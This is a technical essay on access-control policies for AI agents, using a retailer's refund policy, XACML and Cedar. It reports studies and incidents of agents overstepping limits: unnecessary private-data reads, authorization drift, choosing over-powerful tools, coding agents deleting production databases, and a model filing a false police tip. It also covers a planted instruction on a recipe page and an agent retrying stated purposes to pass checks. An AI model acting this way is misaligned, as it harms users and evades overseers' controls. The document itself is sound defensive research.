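Most policies and properties start as English sentences, and people make mistakes when translating them. A mistake can be as small as the one in AWS's example from the previous section, where "$500 or less" became a test for less than 500. *Cedar* notes that developers who write access rules directly into an application's code can easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, and mistakes of this kind account for four of the 25 most serious software weaknesses of 2023.

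In *The Logic of XACML*, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011) argue that describing the XACML standard in English paragraphs leads to ambiguity and misinterpretation. They also find that two earlier attempts to express it in formal logic gave different results from the standard in some cases. The current text still contains a contradiction. Its security chapter requires an enforcement point to refuse access without an explicit Permit, but cites a section that also defines the permit-biased enforcement point, which allows access unless the decision is Deny.

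The example hospital policy from Ramli and colleagues shows how translating an English rule into a formal one can allow too much access or too little. The English rule lets only the patient read a patient record, or a guardian if the patient is under 18. The formal version is a permit rule, which can't express "only", so it doesn't stop another rule in the same policy from letting every doctor and nurse read any record. A hospital probably wants them to have that access, but the English rule excludes them. The formal rule also applies only to requesters who are patients themselves, so it doesn't permit a mother who isn't a patient to read her child's record.

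A validator catches only mistakes that conflict with the schema. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a policy that refers to the type "Uzer". The policy alone doesn't show whether the writer meant "User", and without a schema the policy would never match anything. This typo causes refusals in a permit policy, but in a forbid policy it removes a restriction, and the people who gain access have little reason to report it.

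Language models now do some of this translation. Zhou and Zhang describe GuardAgent, which generates code to check an agent's actions, and ShieldAgent, which extracts logical rules from policy documents and refines them. They note that the code and rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. The available attributes also limit what such a system can express. Suppose a model must translate "refund late parcels only when the customer has asked", but no attribute records what the customer asked for. The model would have to drop that condition or replace it with one it can test, such as whether the customer has sent a message. Either version could pass validation.

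The retailer could have a person and a model separately translate the same sentence into a policy, then run the equivalence analysis on the two policies. If the policies differ, the solver would produce a specific refund for the manager to decide on. If both translations had dropped the same condition, the analysis would not detect the omission.

### Restrictions lost between systems

A correct policy's restrictions can be lost before they reach the system that carries out the action. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy correctly restricts both the content and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that contains only a general permission to send mail. When the agent tries to send something to Bob, the mail service follows its own rules correctly: it checks the credential, finds it valid and sends the message.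 Checking more carefully that the credential is genuine would not help, because the credential doesn't contain the restrictions.

Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a containment condition. Everything that the credentials and checks allow in practice must be something that the approved policy also allows:

*α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

*P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. *E(M(P))* is everything those controls let the agent do. The mapping *α* translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from a call to a mail server to "this content went to this person". *⟦P⟧* is the set of effects the policy allows, and ⊆ means everything in the left set is also in the right set.

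For the user's policy, *⟦P⟧* contains one effect, sending the summary to Alice. The general mail permission allows sending anything to anyone, so the left side also includes a message to Bob, and the condition fails. The condition only forbids allowing too much, so it would hold if the controls blocked all mail, but then Alice would never get her summary.

Refunds can go wrong in the same way. The gateway enforces the $500 limit, but suppose the payment system accepts any request with a refund credential. If a developer gives the agent another route to the payment system, such as a script that calls it directly, a $900 refund succeeds. An analysis of the Cedar policies would not find this, because the policies still prohibit a $900 refund and the script's request is never checked against them.

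A program can check the containment condition only if the policy and the descriptions of what each tool does use logic simple enough for the program always to reach an answer. The mapping must also cover every resource a call might affect, and the agent must have no way around the checks. For policies about the order of actions or about running totals, the sets must contain whole histories instead of single effects.

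The mapping is often the hard part, because a tool's name and arguments may not show what the tool does. AC4A, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, relies on each application to supply functions that work out which permissions a call needs. If such a function is wrong, the engine applies the right rule to an inaccurate description of the call. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and what the tool may change in other systems. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the policy before each call. Errors in a contract would block useful work if it lists too much, or let unauthorised actions through if it leaves something out.

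Contracts also go out of date. The supplier of the retailer's refund tool could update it to send a copy of each order to an outside analytics company without changing the tool's name or arguments. Every rule in the refund policy would then give the same decision as before.

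## Why satisfied attributes can approve the wrong action

Suppose the retailer has fixed all of these problems. Its rules match what the managers meant, the attribute values are current, and every refund goes through the gateway. At 11:00 on a Monday, two support agents in the western region each call the refund tool for $120, both on western orders with no fraud flag. One agent is handling a ticket in which the customer asked for that refund. An employee asked the other agent only to summarise the week's complaints, but after reading an angry one, it tries to refund that customer.

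The policy permits both refunds and could not do otherwise. If *x* stands for all the attribute values that the policy tests in a request, then for any two requests

*x₁ = x₂ ⟹ f(x₁) = f(x₂)*.

The order numbers differ, but no rule tests them. A manager can change the rules so the policy refuses the unwanted refund, but it will then refuse the wanted one too. A more expressive policy language would not help, because any function of the attributes the rules test gives both requests the same decision, which is wrong for one of the two customers.

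### Counting the unavoidable errors

How much this matters depends on how often agents make unwanted requests. In an invented example, the retailer's agents make 1,000 refund requests with the same attributes, and somebody wanted all but 30 of the refunds. A policy that permits them all makes 30 errors, while one that denies them all makes 970. Refusing a few at random would be worse than permitting them all, since each refusal would have a 97% chance of blocking a refund that somebody wanted.

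Now the retailer adds an attribute, "refund requested in ticket", which splits the requests into two groups.

| Refund requested in ticket | Wanted | Unwanted | Better decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 957 | 3 | Permit | 3 |
| No | 13 | 27 | Deny | 13 |

The total falls from 30 errors to 16. The 13 customers might have asked by phone, so their tickets contain no request. The other three might have asked for a refund and then accepted a replacement.

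For the general case, let *P(x)* be the share of all requests that have the attribute values *x*, and let *p(x)* be the share of those requests that somebody wanted. Permitting the whole group gives an error rate of 1 − *p(x)* within it, and denying the whole group gives *p(x)*. The best policy takes the smaller of the two for every group, so the least achievable error rate is

*E = Σₓ P(x) · min{p(x), 1 − p(x)}*.

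Statisticians call this the Bayes error. In the example, adding the new attribute reduces it from 0.03 to 0.96 × 3/960 + 0.04 × 13/40 = 0.016.

A new attribute can't raise *E*, because the policy doesn't have to use it. It lowers *E* only if the best decision differs between the groups it creates. Suppose only 15 of the 30 unwanted refunds had been among the 40 with no request in the ticket. Refunds in that group would still be unwanted far more often than the rest (38% against less than 2%), but 25 of the 40 would be wanted. Permitting both groups would still be best, and the policy would still make 30 errors.

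The retailer can only estimate *p(x)*, by having people review a sample of past refunds and decide which ones somebody wanted. It should also take into account that the two errors rarely cost the same. Let *a* be the cost of permitting an unwanted refund and *b* the cost of denying a wanted one. Permitting a request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and denying it has an expected cost of *pb*, so the policy should permit the request when

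*p > a / (a + b)*.

Suppose an unwanted refund costs the retailer the full $120, and a wrong refusal costs $4 of an employee's time to fix. The threshold for permitting a request is then 120/124, or about 96.8%. Without the new attribute, 97% of the requests are wanted, so permitting them all costs $3,600, slightly less than the $3,880 cost of denying them all. With the attribute, the cost drops to $412, from 3 unwanted refunds at $120 each and 13 wrong refusals at $4 each. If a wrong refusal cost only $3, a policy without the attribute should deny all 1,000 requests, even though 970 of those refusals would be wrong.

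In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of threshold to explain why agents make unnecessary calls. In their model, an agent estimates how likely it is that the task needs a particular tool, and calls the tool if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If an agent behaves as though missing a needed tool were nine times as bad as calling an unneeded one, its threshold is 10%. It will then try many calls that the retailer, whose threshold is 96.8%, would refuse if it had the same information. Zhang and colleagues fitted this account after seeing the data and present it as an interpretation. They do not claim that models calculate how bad each error would be.

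### What richer attributes can fix

A defender of ABAC could reasonably reply that the 30 errors may have occurred only because the retailer chose its attributes badly. Hu and colleagues wrote that only the policy language and the richness of the available attributes limit what a policy can express. An attribute that recorded whether somebody wanted each refund would reduce *E* to zero, and XACML or Cedar could test it in one line.

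The equal-attributes argument doesn't refute this reply, but it shows how much the reply depends on the word "available". The retailer can close the gap only by finding an attribute that indicates the purpose of the run, has a value before the decision, and comes from a source the retailer can trust.

Even a careful reading of the user's request does not always reveal its purpose. Zhang and colleagues built a test in which agents used tools that read private data to answer requests such as "check my balance". Two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that each request literally required, and they agreed closely. People then judged 340 of the calls agents had made to tools outside those sets.

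| Wording of the request | Extra calls judged | Unwanted | Neutral | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 30 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Moderately specific | 105 | 79.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Vague | 205 | 63.9% | 20.5% | 15.6% |

A policy that used the annotators' labels as an attribute would have refused all 340 calls, including about 40 that people wanted. That is much better than permitting the roughly 242 they did not want. But producing these labels took two trained people and a written procedure, which no company has for each tool call.

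Other attributes can't be used because they become available only after the action. A customer who replies "I wanted a replacement, not my money back" gives excellent evidence that the refund was unwanted, but the reply comes an hour too late to prevent it. Similarly, an agent looking for the cause of a delay often can't tell whether the warehouse log is relevant until it has opened it.

An attribute that the agent can set itself may be worse than having no attribute. Suppose the model, not the ticket system, fills in "refund requested in ticket", and writes "yes" on the 27 unwanted requests where the true answer is "no". The policy then permits all 30 unwanted refunds and still refuses the 13 customers who asked by phone. That makes 43 errors, up from 30 before the retailer added the attribute.

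The attribute is also useful only for refunds, so the retailer would need other attributes for an agent's requests to read an address or send a message.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, set out what a complete decision would have to take into account. They define the context of an agent's action at step *t* as

*Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, S_auth,t, G)*.

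Here *p* is the user's prompt (not the probability above), *Trₜ₋₁* records the agent's earlier actions and their results, and *Mₜ* is its memory. *Eₜ* is the state of outside systems, *S_auth,t* is the set of authenticated sources, and *G* is a graph of who may access what. The refund policy takes its inputs from *Eₜ*, *S_auth,t* and *G*, but the two $120 refunds differ in *p* and *Trₜ₋₁*.

To use that information, Siu and colleagues define a function *Hₐ* that returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective, given the steps so far, and 0 otherwise. An exact *Hₐ* would be the attribute the retailer lacks. They call such functions oracles because each specifies the information a security check requires but not how to compute it. Formal rules or a language model judge can approximate *Hₐ*, but Siu and colleagues consider accurate approximation an open problem.

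### Four kinds of wrong but permitted call

Which attribute might help depends on what is wrong with the call.

| What is wrong | Example at the retailer | Why the policy permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | The agent refunds a customer when asked for a summary | No rule tests what the run is for |
| Argument | The customer is owed a refund on order 48213, and the agent refunds order 48231 | Both orders are in the region, with no fraud flag |
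| Amount of data | The agent reads five years of orders to explain one late parcel | Support staff may read any order in their region |
| Sequence | A caller gets the agent to change the email address on an order, and the agent then sends the invoice there | Each step is routine |

Wrong arguments are often the easiest of these to fix. The retailer could require that the order in the refund call belong to the customer who opened the ticket. Both values are in its databases before the call, and if an interceptor looks them up, the model can't control either one. The rule would not help if the same customer had placed both orders.

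A wrong argument can also come from somebody else's text. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". The assistant buys the right ingredients but charges that card, a choice only the user should have made. Siu and colleagues count this as a security violation, although the purchase serves the user's task.

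Their combined formula would still allow it. The formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the task. But it also requires every action to serve the task, so the source test can never change the result. To catch the payment card, a check would have to examine where each argument came from as well as what the call achieves.

Excess data is harder to limit because some exploration is part of the work. *Context-Aware Authorization for AI Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant to summarise a customer's open issues before a support review. The assistant collects the tickets and escalation history, but it also retrieves legal notes and discussions of pay because somebody linked them to the same customer account. The employee's permissions cover every lookup, yet the summary contains confidential material unrelated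 to the review.

Srivastava also made up 100 such workflows, 35 of which went beyond their original purpose. Role-based permissions caught eight of the 35. A second check, which scored each workflow on how far it had moved from the request and how sensitive the data was, caught 31 but wrongly flagged four of the 65 legitimate workflows. Total errors fell from 27 to eight. This is weak evidence, since the same person designed the check and wrote the cases, but it shows the trade-off between missing workflows that exceed their purpose and flagging legitimate ones.

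Even a perfect judge of single actions can approve a harmful sequence. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later changes the repository's settings so that every user of the machine can read it. Each step might serve the task, so *Hₐ* can be 1 both times, but together the steps expose the file. Siu and colleagues do not offer a full solution, which would have to model how each action changes the systems that later actions depend on. Rules over a session's history, such as cumulative limits, cover the sequences that somebody anticipated.

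### Confused deputies and drift without an attacker

Security engineers have long had a name for one way in which a program misuses valid permissions. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a user who lacks them. In Siu and colleagues' notation, *R* is the set of permitted pairs, and the problem occurs when

*(user, resource) ∉ R* but *(agent, resource) ∈ R*.

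In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work, and it answers.

The refund policy has this weakness. If an employee in the eastern region asks a western agent to refund a western order, the engine compares the order's region with the agent's and permits the refund. The retailer can solve the problem by sending the employee's attributes with the request and requiring both the employee and the agent to satisfy the policy. Adding attributes works here because the login system records the employee's region in advance and the model can't change it.

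Checking the employee's attributes as well as the agent's wouldn't have stopped the $180 refund for the late parcel if the employee who asked about the parcel also worked in western support. That employee could have made the same refund personally, so both sets of attributes would have passed.

People sometimes use "confused deputy" for these cases too. Srivastava's article applies the term to agents in general, although the employee in its main example had access to all the records. Siu and colleagues would call the legal and pay lookups capability misuse. In capability misuse, the agent has permission for an action and the run as a whole is on course, but the action does not serve the task (*Hₐ* = 0). Comparing the user's permissions with the agent's will catch a confused deputy but miss capability misuse.

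Task drift is a change in the course of the whole run. Siu and colleagues define a function *H_Tr* that returns 1 if the steps so far are consistent with the user's objective. They define task drift as *H_Tr* = 0 without approval from an authenticated source. For example, the cooking assistant drifts if it starts browsing pans and adds one to the cart, though nobody told it to buy a pan. No attacker is involved in this case, and the assistant drifts because the recipe recommends a brand.

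It is not always clear whether *Hₐ* should be 0 or 1. According to Siu and colleagues, a debugging agent that goes on to examine related security libraries has not drifted, because this serves the original goal. They also say that a cooking assistant misuses its capabilities if it checks the user's medical records for dietary restrictions before suggesting recipes. But a user with a severe nut allergy might want that check. The correct value depends on what this user wanted, which the request "suggest some recipes" does not specify.

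Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, use a stricter definition that is easier to measure. They describe the limits of a task as *B = (D, T, S, H)*, for the data the agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may go on. If *φ(aᵢ, B)* is 1 when action *aᵢ* crosses a limit and 0 when it doesn't, the run has drifted if

*Σᵢ φ(aᵢ, B) > 0*

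and the agent crossed the limit in pursuit of its own task, without an outside instruction. A single unnecessary lookup is enough. In their opening example, an agent that somebody has asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but it also queries private sales records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents have done the most visible damage of this kind. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two cases. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration, along with a backup on the same storage volume. The software did not ask a person to confirm this deletion.

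In both cases the database executed the command, so the agent must have been using credentials that allowed it to delete data. An attribute such as "environment = production" would have helped, since a policy could then refuse deletions in production or require confirmation. But that attribute would not establish whether a deletion served its intended purpose during a migration, which sometimes requires deleting old production tables.

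Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour by the company's Claude models. Most involved getting around a restriction, but the form submissions did not, because the websites accepted the forms normally.

The case that drew the most attention began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. It filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

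Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and any destructive submission, but "did not rule out form submissions". Like a permit-biased enforcement point, such a list allows whatever no rule forbids. The list was also only text addressed to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

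The tip had little effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police found it marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, and they did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that, judging from the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The website could not check for that difference, because a witness with real information and a model making up an example would have filled in the same fields, and either could have left the name and contact details blank.

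Search Engine Journal describes two other cases from the same report. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or was closed by the model by accident. In effect, it used the wrong argument. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the right form several times when it should not have, because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, and it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

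### How often agents exceed a harmless task

Several teams measured this behaviour in 2026, using tasks with no attacker and no harmful request. Their figures range from almost zero to about 65%, largely because they counted different things under different conditions.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often agents read private data unnecessarily. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas such as banking, healthcare and travel, each with six tools. They judged that an agent had exceeded the request if it called more tools than the annotators' minimal set. All seven models did so, averaging about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed the most needed tools, so its low ratio may reflect calling too few tools overall.

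The wording of the request had the largest effect. Zhang and colleagues wrote precise, moderately specific and vague versions of each request, all of which needed the same tools. The precise versions produced almost no extra calls, while the vague ones led agents to call about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed. In half of the extra calls, agents explored information closely related to the request. In most of the rest, they anticipated a follow-up question or tried to make the answer more complete. Making the models' output less random did not reduce the number of extra calls.

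Agents with more tools also made more unnecessary calls, up to a point. The ratio of actual to necessary calls rose as the researchers increased the number of tools from four to 24, then levelled off at about two. This suggests that removing a few tools from the retailer's agent, which has 40, may change little.

To tempt agents, Cao and colleagues gave each of their 648 tasks an unauthorised shortcut that looks useful, though every task can be finished within the limits. The more capable of the 13 models crossed a limit in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and crossed a limit in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick crossed one in only 3%, but it completed only 27% and so had fewer chances to overstep.

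Those percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and they kept a task only if models took an unauthorised shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of the 13, which is partly what one would expect from selecting tasks this way. A reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and found that the authorised route was workable in only 14. However, at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without crossing a limit, so most of the violations were avoidable.

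For the three models that crossed limits most often, a task that led to a violation at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs. Agents tended to collect excess data in the first half of a run and to go beyond the scope of the task in the second half. A check at the start of a run would therefore miss many of these violations.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary technical failures make agents more likely to use tools with more power than they need. In each of its 544 scenarios, an agent could choose among three limited tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. When the researchers made the limited tools fail with temporary faults such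 as connection errors, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. At the retailer, an order database that times out twice might lead an agent to try an administrator's tool, and a policy that permits both tools would allow it.

Qu and colleagues studied coding agents, which can mistakenly destroy files as well as expose them. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs included at least one unauthorised action, depending on the product and the model.

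The product often mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to control agents from outside the model, but NIST warned that people start approving frequent questions without reading them. The measured rates may be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

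In a smaller test, Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios and removed only the paragraph that stated what the user had consented to. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was much weaker when other features of the scenarios also varied, falling from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 for another model, GLM-4.6.

A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found unauthorised actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks in 10,000 runs with four coding agents and five models. In one example, a user asks only to migrate an old database, and all four agent and model pairs shown expose production passwords along the way. The benchmark generates scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so the rate is probably lower in everyday work.

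In another experiment directly relevant to the refund policy, Zhang and colleagues put a list of permitted tools in the agent's prompt. When the list contained exactly the tools that the request needed, unnecessary calls almost disappeared, and the agents still called about 95% of the necessary tools. When the researchers added tools that the request did not need, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of tools added.

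## Stating the purpose as an attribute

The policy made the same decision on both $120 refunds because they did not differ in any attribute it tested. The direct remedy is to add an attribute for purpose. The retailer labels each resource or operation with the purposes it may serve, every request states a purpose, and the policy compares the two. Suppose the refund tool's label allows only "compensation", and the agent summarising complaints has to send its requests under "reporting". The policy then refuses that agent's refund and still permits the one the customer asked for.

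Researchers developed this approach, called purpose-based access control, to protect personal data in databases. A company may promise to use customer details only for billing and for fixing problems with its service, without specifying which employees may read them. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li argue that traditional access control is a poor fit for such promises because it governs who performs which action on which data, not what the data is used for.

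### Labels and the purpose tree

Byun and Li arrange a company's purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. The main part of their example looks like this:

```
General-Purpose
├── Admin
│   ├── Profiling
│   └── Analysis
├── Purchase
├── Shipping
└── Marketing
    ├── Direct
    │   ├── D-Email
    │   │   ├── Special-Offers
    │   │   └── Service-Updates
    │   └── D-Phone
    └── Third-Party
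        ├── T-Email
        └── T-Postal
```

Each label has a set of allowed purposes, *AIP*, and a set of prohibited ones, *PIP*. Together they imply a set *I* of purposes for which people may use the data:

*I = AIP↓ − PIP↕*

The arrow ↓ adds everything below the listed purposes in the tree, and ↕ adds everything above and below them. A request complies if its purpose is in *I*.

Prohibiting a purpose also rules out the more general purposes above it, because a request "for marketing" could include the kind of marketing that the label prohibits. A request with a vague purpose therefore tends to get less data than one with a specific purpose.

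In Byun and Li's worked example, a label allows Admin and Direct but prohibits D-Email.

| Set | Purposes |
|---|---|
| *AIP↓* | Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct, D-Email, D-Phone, Special-Offers, Service-Updates |
| *PIP↕* | D-Email, Special-Offers, Service-Updates, Direct, Marketing, General-Purpose |
| *I*, as published | Admin, Profiling, Analysis |

The published answer wrongly omits D-Phone. The formula keeps D-Phone because it is in the first set and not in the second, so the company could still use the data to phone customers. An administrator who relied on the published answer would think the label is stricter than it is.

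The prohibited set isn't strictly necessary, since anyone can rewrite a label as a longer list of allowed purposes. Byun and Li keep it partly because it's compact. "Everything except third-party marketing" takes two entries, while the equivalent list of allowed purposes takes four. The prohibited set also provides a guarantee, because a prohibition overrides any permission in the same label. Byun and Li's example is a company that, to comply with US law on children's privacy, decides never to use data about children under 13 for marketing.

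### Queries that state a purpose

In this model, users add a purpose to each database query:

```
SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing
```

The database modifies the query to return only data whose labels allow marketing. In Byun and Li's sample table of three customers, John's label prohibits using his name for marketing and the other two allow any use of theirs, so the query returns Paul and Jack. A query for incomes "FOR marketing" would return only Paul's. Jack has prohibited only third-party marketing, but that also rules out marketing in general, so an employee who wants his income has to give direct marketing as the purpose.

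A label can cover a whole table, a column, a row or a single value. Labelling single values lets each customer make different choices about each detail. An address, though, usually needs only one label for all its parts.

The database also checks whether the user may claim the stated purpose. An administrator authorises purposes for roles, and can attach conditions. In one example, members of the e-marketing team may claim Service-Updates only if their record lists Service-Updates as their job and the time is between 9:00 and 17:00. A claim is valid if the user meets the conditions and the claimed purpose is the authorised one or a purpose below it in the tree.

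This stops a warehouse worker from claiming a marketing purpose, but it can't establish that a valid claim is true. Somebody on the e-marketing team who wants customers' addresses for a private business can write "FOR Service-Updates" at 10:00 and pass every check.

### How a system learns the purpose of an agent's request

Byun and Li consider three ways to determine the purpose of an access and admit a weakness in each. They choose to have users state the purpose, with the role check as a safeguard. They write that without this check, the method requires complete trust in the users.

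An agent writes its own requests, so the model would also write the purpose. On the late-parcel run, it could give "compensation" as the purpose of the $180 refund. The role check would accept this, because support agents sometimes have to compensate customers. A planted note could also tell the model which purpose to write.

If the gateway's error message mentions a mismatch, the model may simply try another purpose. Let *f(x, q)* be the decision on a request with attributes *x* and stated purpose *q*, and let *Q* be the purposes the agent's role may claim. An agent that keeps trying can get the request through whenever

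*f(x, q) = Permit for at least one q in Q*.

Against such an agent, the new attribute blocks only requests that fail under every purpose in *Q*. The broader the agent's job, the larger *Q* is and the less the attribute restricts the agent.

The second method is to register each application with a purpose. This works when the application can do only a few specific things. The retailer's nightly job for cancelled orders could be registered for "cancellation", and nobody would need to trust anything it wrote. But Byun and Li say the method can't handle complex applications that use various data for several purposes, and a support agent fits that description well. The retailer could use separate agents for delivery enquiries and compensation, but then it would have to decide which agent gets a complaint that involves both.

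The third method is to infer the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department uses a particular application to look up a customer's address during business hours, the system can reasonably infer that the purpose is shipping. Byun and Li warn that it may be difficult to do this both accurately and efficiently. The attributes in the refund policy are the same for both $120 refunds, so the system would have to look at the employee's message, perhaps using a language model.

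The retailer can get a more reliable value by recording the purpose before the model starts. The staff website might have one button for delivery enquiries and another for compensation, and the login system could put the employee's choice in the agent's token. A Cedar policy could then test it:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { principal has purpose && principal.purpose == "compensation" };
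```

This would stop the $180 refund, even if the purpose were missing. It would also stop a refund that the customer deserved if the employee had pressed the delivery button before learning that the courier had lost the parcel. Someone would then have to start a second run or approve a change of purpose. If the retailer avoided this by replacing both buttons with "customer service" and allowing refunds under that purpose, the unwanted refund would go through.

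### XACML's privacy profile and its faulty rule

XACML has had standard attributes for purpose since version 2.0. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Privacy Policy Profile Version 1.0* (2015) contains the current definitions. The resource-purpose attribute records why an organisation collected the data, and the data's owner should know about that purpose and consent to it. The action-purpose attribute gives the purpose of the current request, and its values can form a hierarchy. The profile is meant to enforce two OECD privacy principles from 1980, which require organisations to specify why they collect personal data and to limit its use accordingly.

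The profile includes a rule for comparing the two attributes. An earlier version said the rule denied access unless the purposes matched, but Legg (2012), in *Broken Rule in Privacy Policy Profile*, reported that it didn't. The rule passed two bags of values to a function that accepts only single values. Even with that error fixed, it was a permit rule, so it allowed access when the purposes matched and had no effect when they didn't.

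Suppose the retailer collected a customer's email address for deliveries, and another rule lets employees read customer records. An employee requests the address for marketing. Under deny-overrides, the two versions give the following results.

| Purpose rule | Its result | Employee rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: permit if the purposes match | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit |
| Legg's: deny unless the purposes match | Deny | Permit | Deny |

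The original rule protected the address only if no other rule could permit the request. It has the same flaw as a refund limit written into one permit rule, which another permit rule can bypass. Legg proposed changing the rule's effect to Deny and negating its condition. His version also denies access when the purpose is missing, because an empty bag matches nothing.

According to the profile's revision history, the editor fixed the rule in January 2014, almost two years after Legg's message. A public review that spring raised more problems. The profile covered only lists of allowed purposes for a resource, but Jafari (2014), in *Comments on XACML Privacy Policy v1.0 profile*, pointed out that organisations also attach purposes to actions, people and circumstances, as in "printing is only allowed for the purpose of treatment".

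A reply in the same thread doubted that it managed even that. Both attributes can have several values, and the rule is satisfied if any requested purpose matches any purpose of the resource. A request for "treatment" and "research" would therefore get access to a medical record that the patient had released only for treatment. If *A* is the set of purposes in the request and *R* the set for the resource, and a match means that the two are identical, the rule tests whether

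*A ∩ R ≠ ∅*.

The reply suggested that every requested purpose should have a match:

*A ⊆ R*.

An agent could exploit the first test by listing every purpose it may claim on every request. Under the second test, each extra purpose makes a refusal more likely. But the second test would also need a separate check that the request states a purpose, because an empty set of purposes is a subset of every set and would pass.

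The reply also objected to lists of prohibited purposes, which Jafari had included among the common forms. If a company thinks of a new use for its data after customers have consented, a list of prohibitions allows that use by default. Byun and Li's labels avoid this because their prohibitions only remove purposes from an allowed set. But a label that allows General-Purpose has the same weakness, since it covers any purpose later added to the tree.

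In October 2014 the editor turned the rule into a non-binding example. The version that OASIS approved in January 2015 has the corrected Deny rule, but it still accepts a request if any one purpose matches. To conform to the profile, a product only has to use one of the two attributes as defined, so it could record the purpose of every request without ever comparing it with anything.

### Purposes in tokens for agents

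Several current proposals put a purpose in a signed token or in a record of what a user has delegated to an agent. Most extend OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an application get limited access to a user's account without the user's password. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that expire within six months unless updated.

The most established proposal is *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group. It describes a short-lived signed token that accompanies a request through a company's internal services. In the draft's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, and the token fixes the action, the stock and the quantity so that no service along the way can change them. At the retailer, such a token could fix the order number and the amount of a refund.

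A year earlier, IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2025) required a separate "purp" field for the purpose or intent of the transaction. The service requesting a token supplied this value in the "scope" parameter, which OAuth usually uses for a set of permissions. In June 2025 Joe DeCock argued on the working group's mailing list that this would confuse people, and proposed a separate purpose parameter. Fletcher replied that the underlying standard already defined the scope parameter and that OAuth had never settled what a scope means.

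In January 2026, Tulshibagwale and colleagues released version 07 of the draft, which renamed the purpose field "scope". The value in the example is still "trade.stocks", which describes a kind of action but not the reason for it. The retailer's equivalent might be "refund.order", which would be the same for both $120 refunds.

*Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (Barney, Pioli and Watson, 2026) keeps a task's purpose, such as "Q4 revenue audit", as a separate attribute. The user's identity provider signs it at the start, and agents that later receive part of the task may not change it. Each handover adds a narrower purpose. Software outside the agent compares this narrower purpose with the permitted scope by matching tags in a policy.

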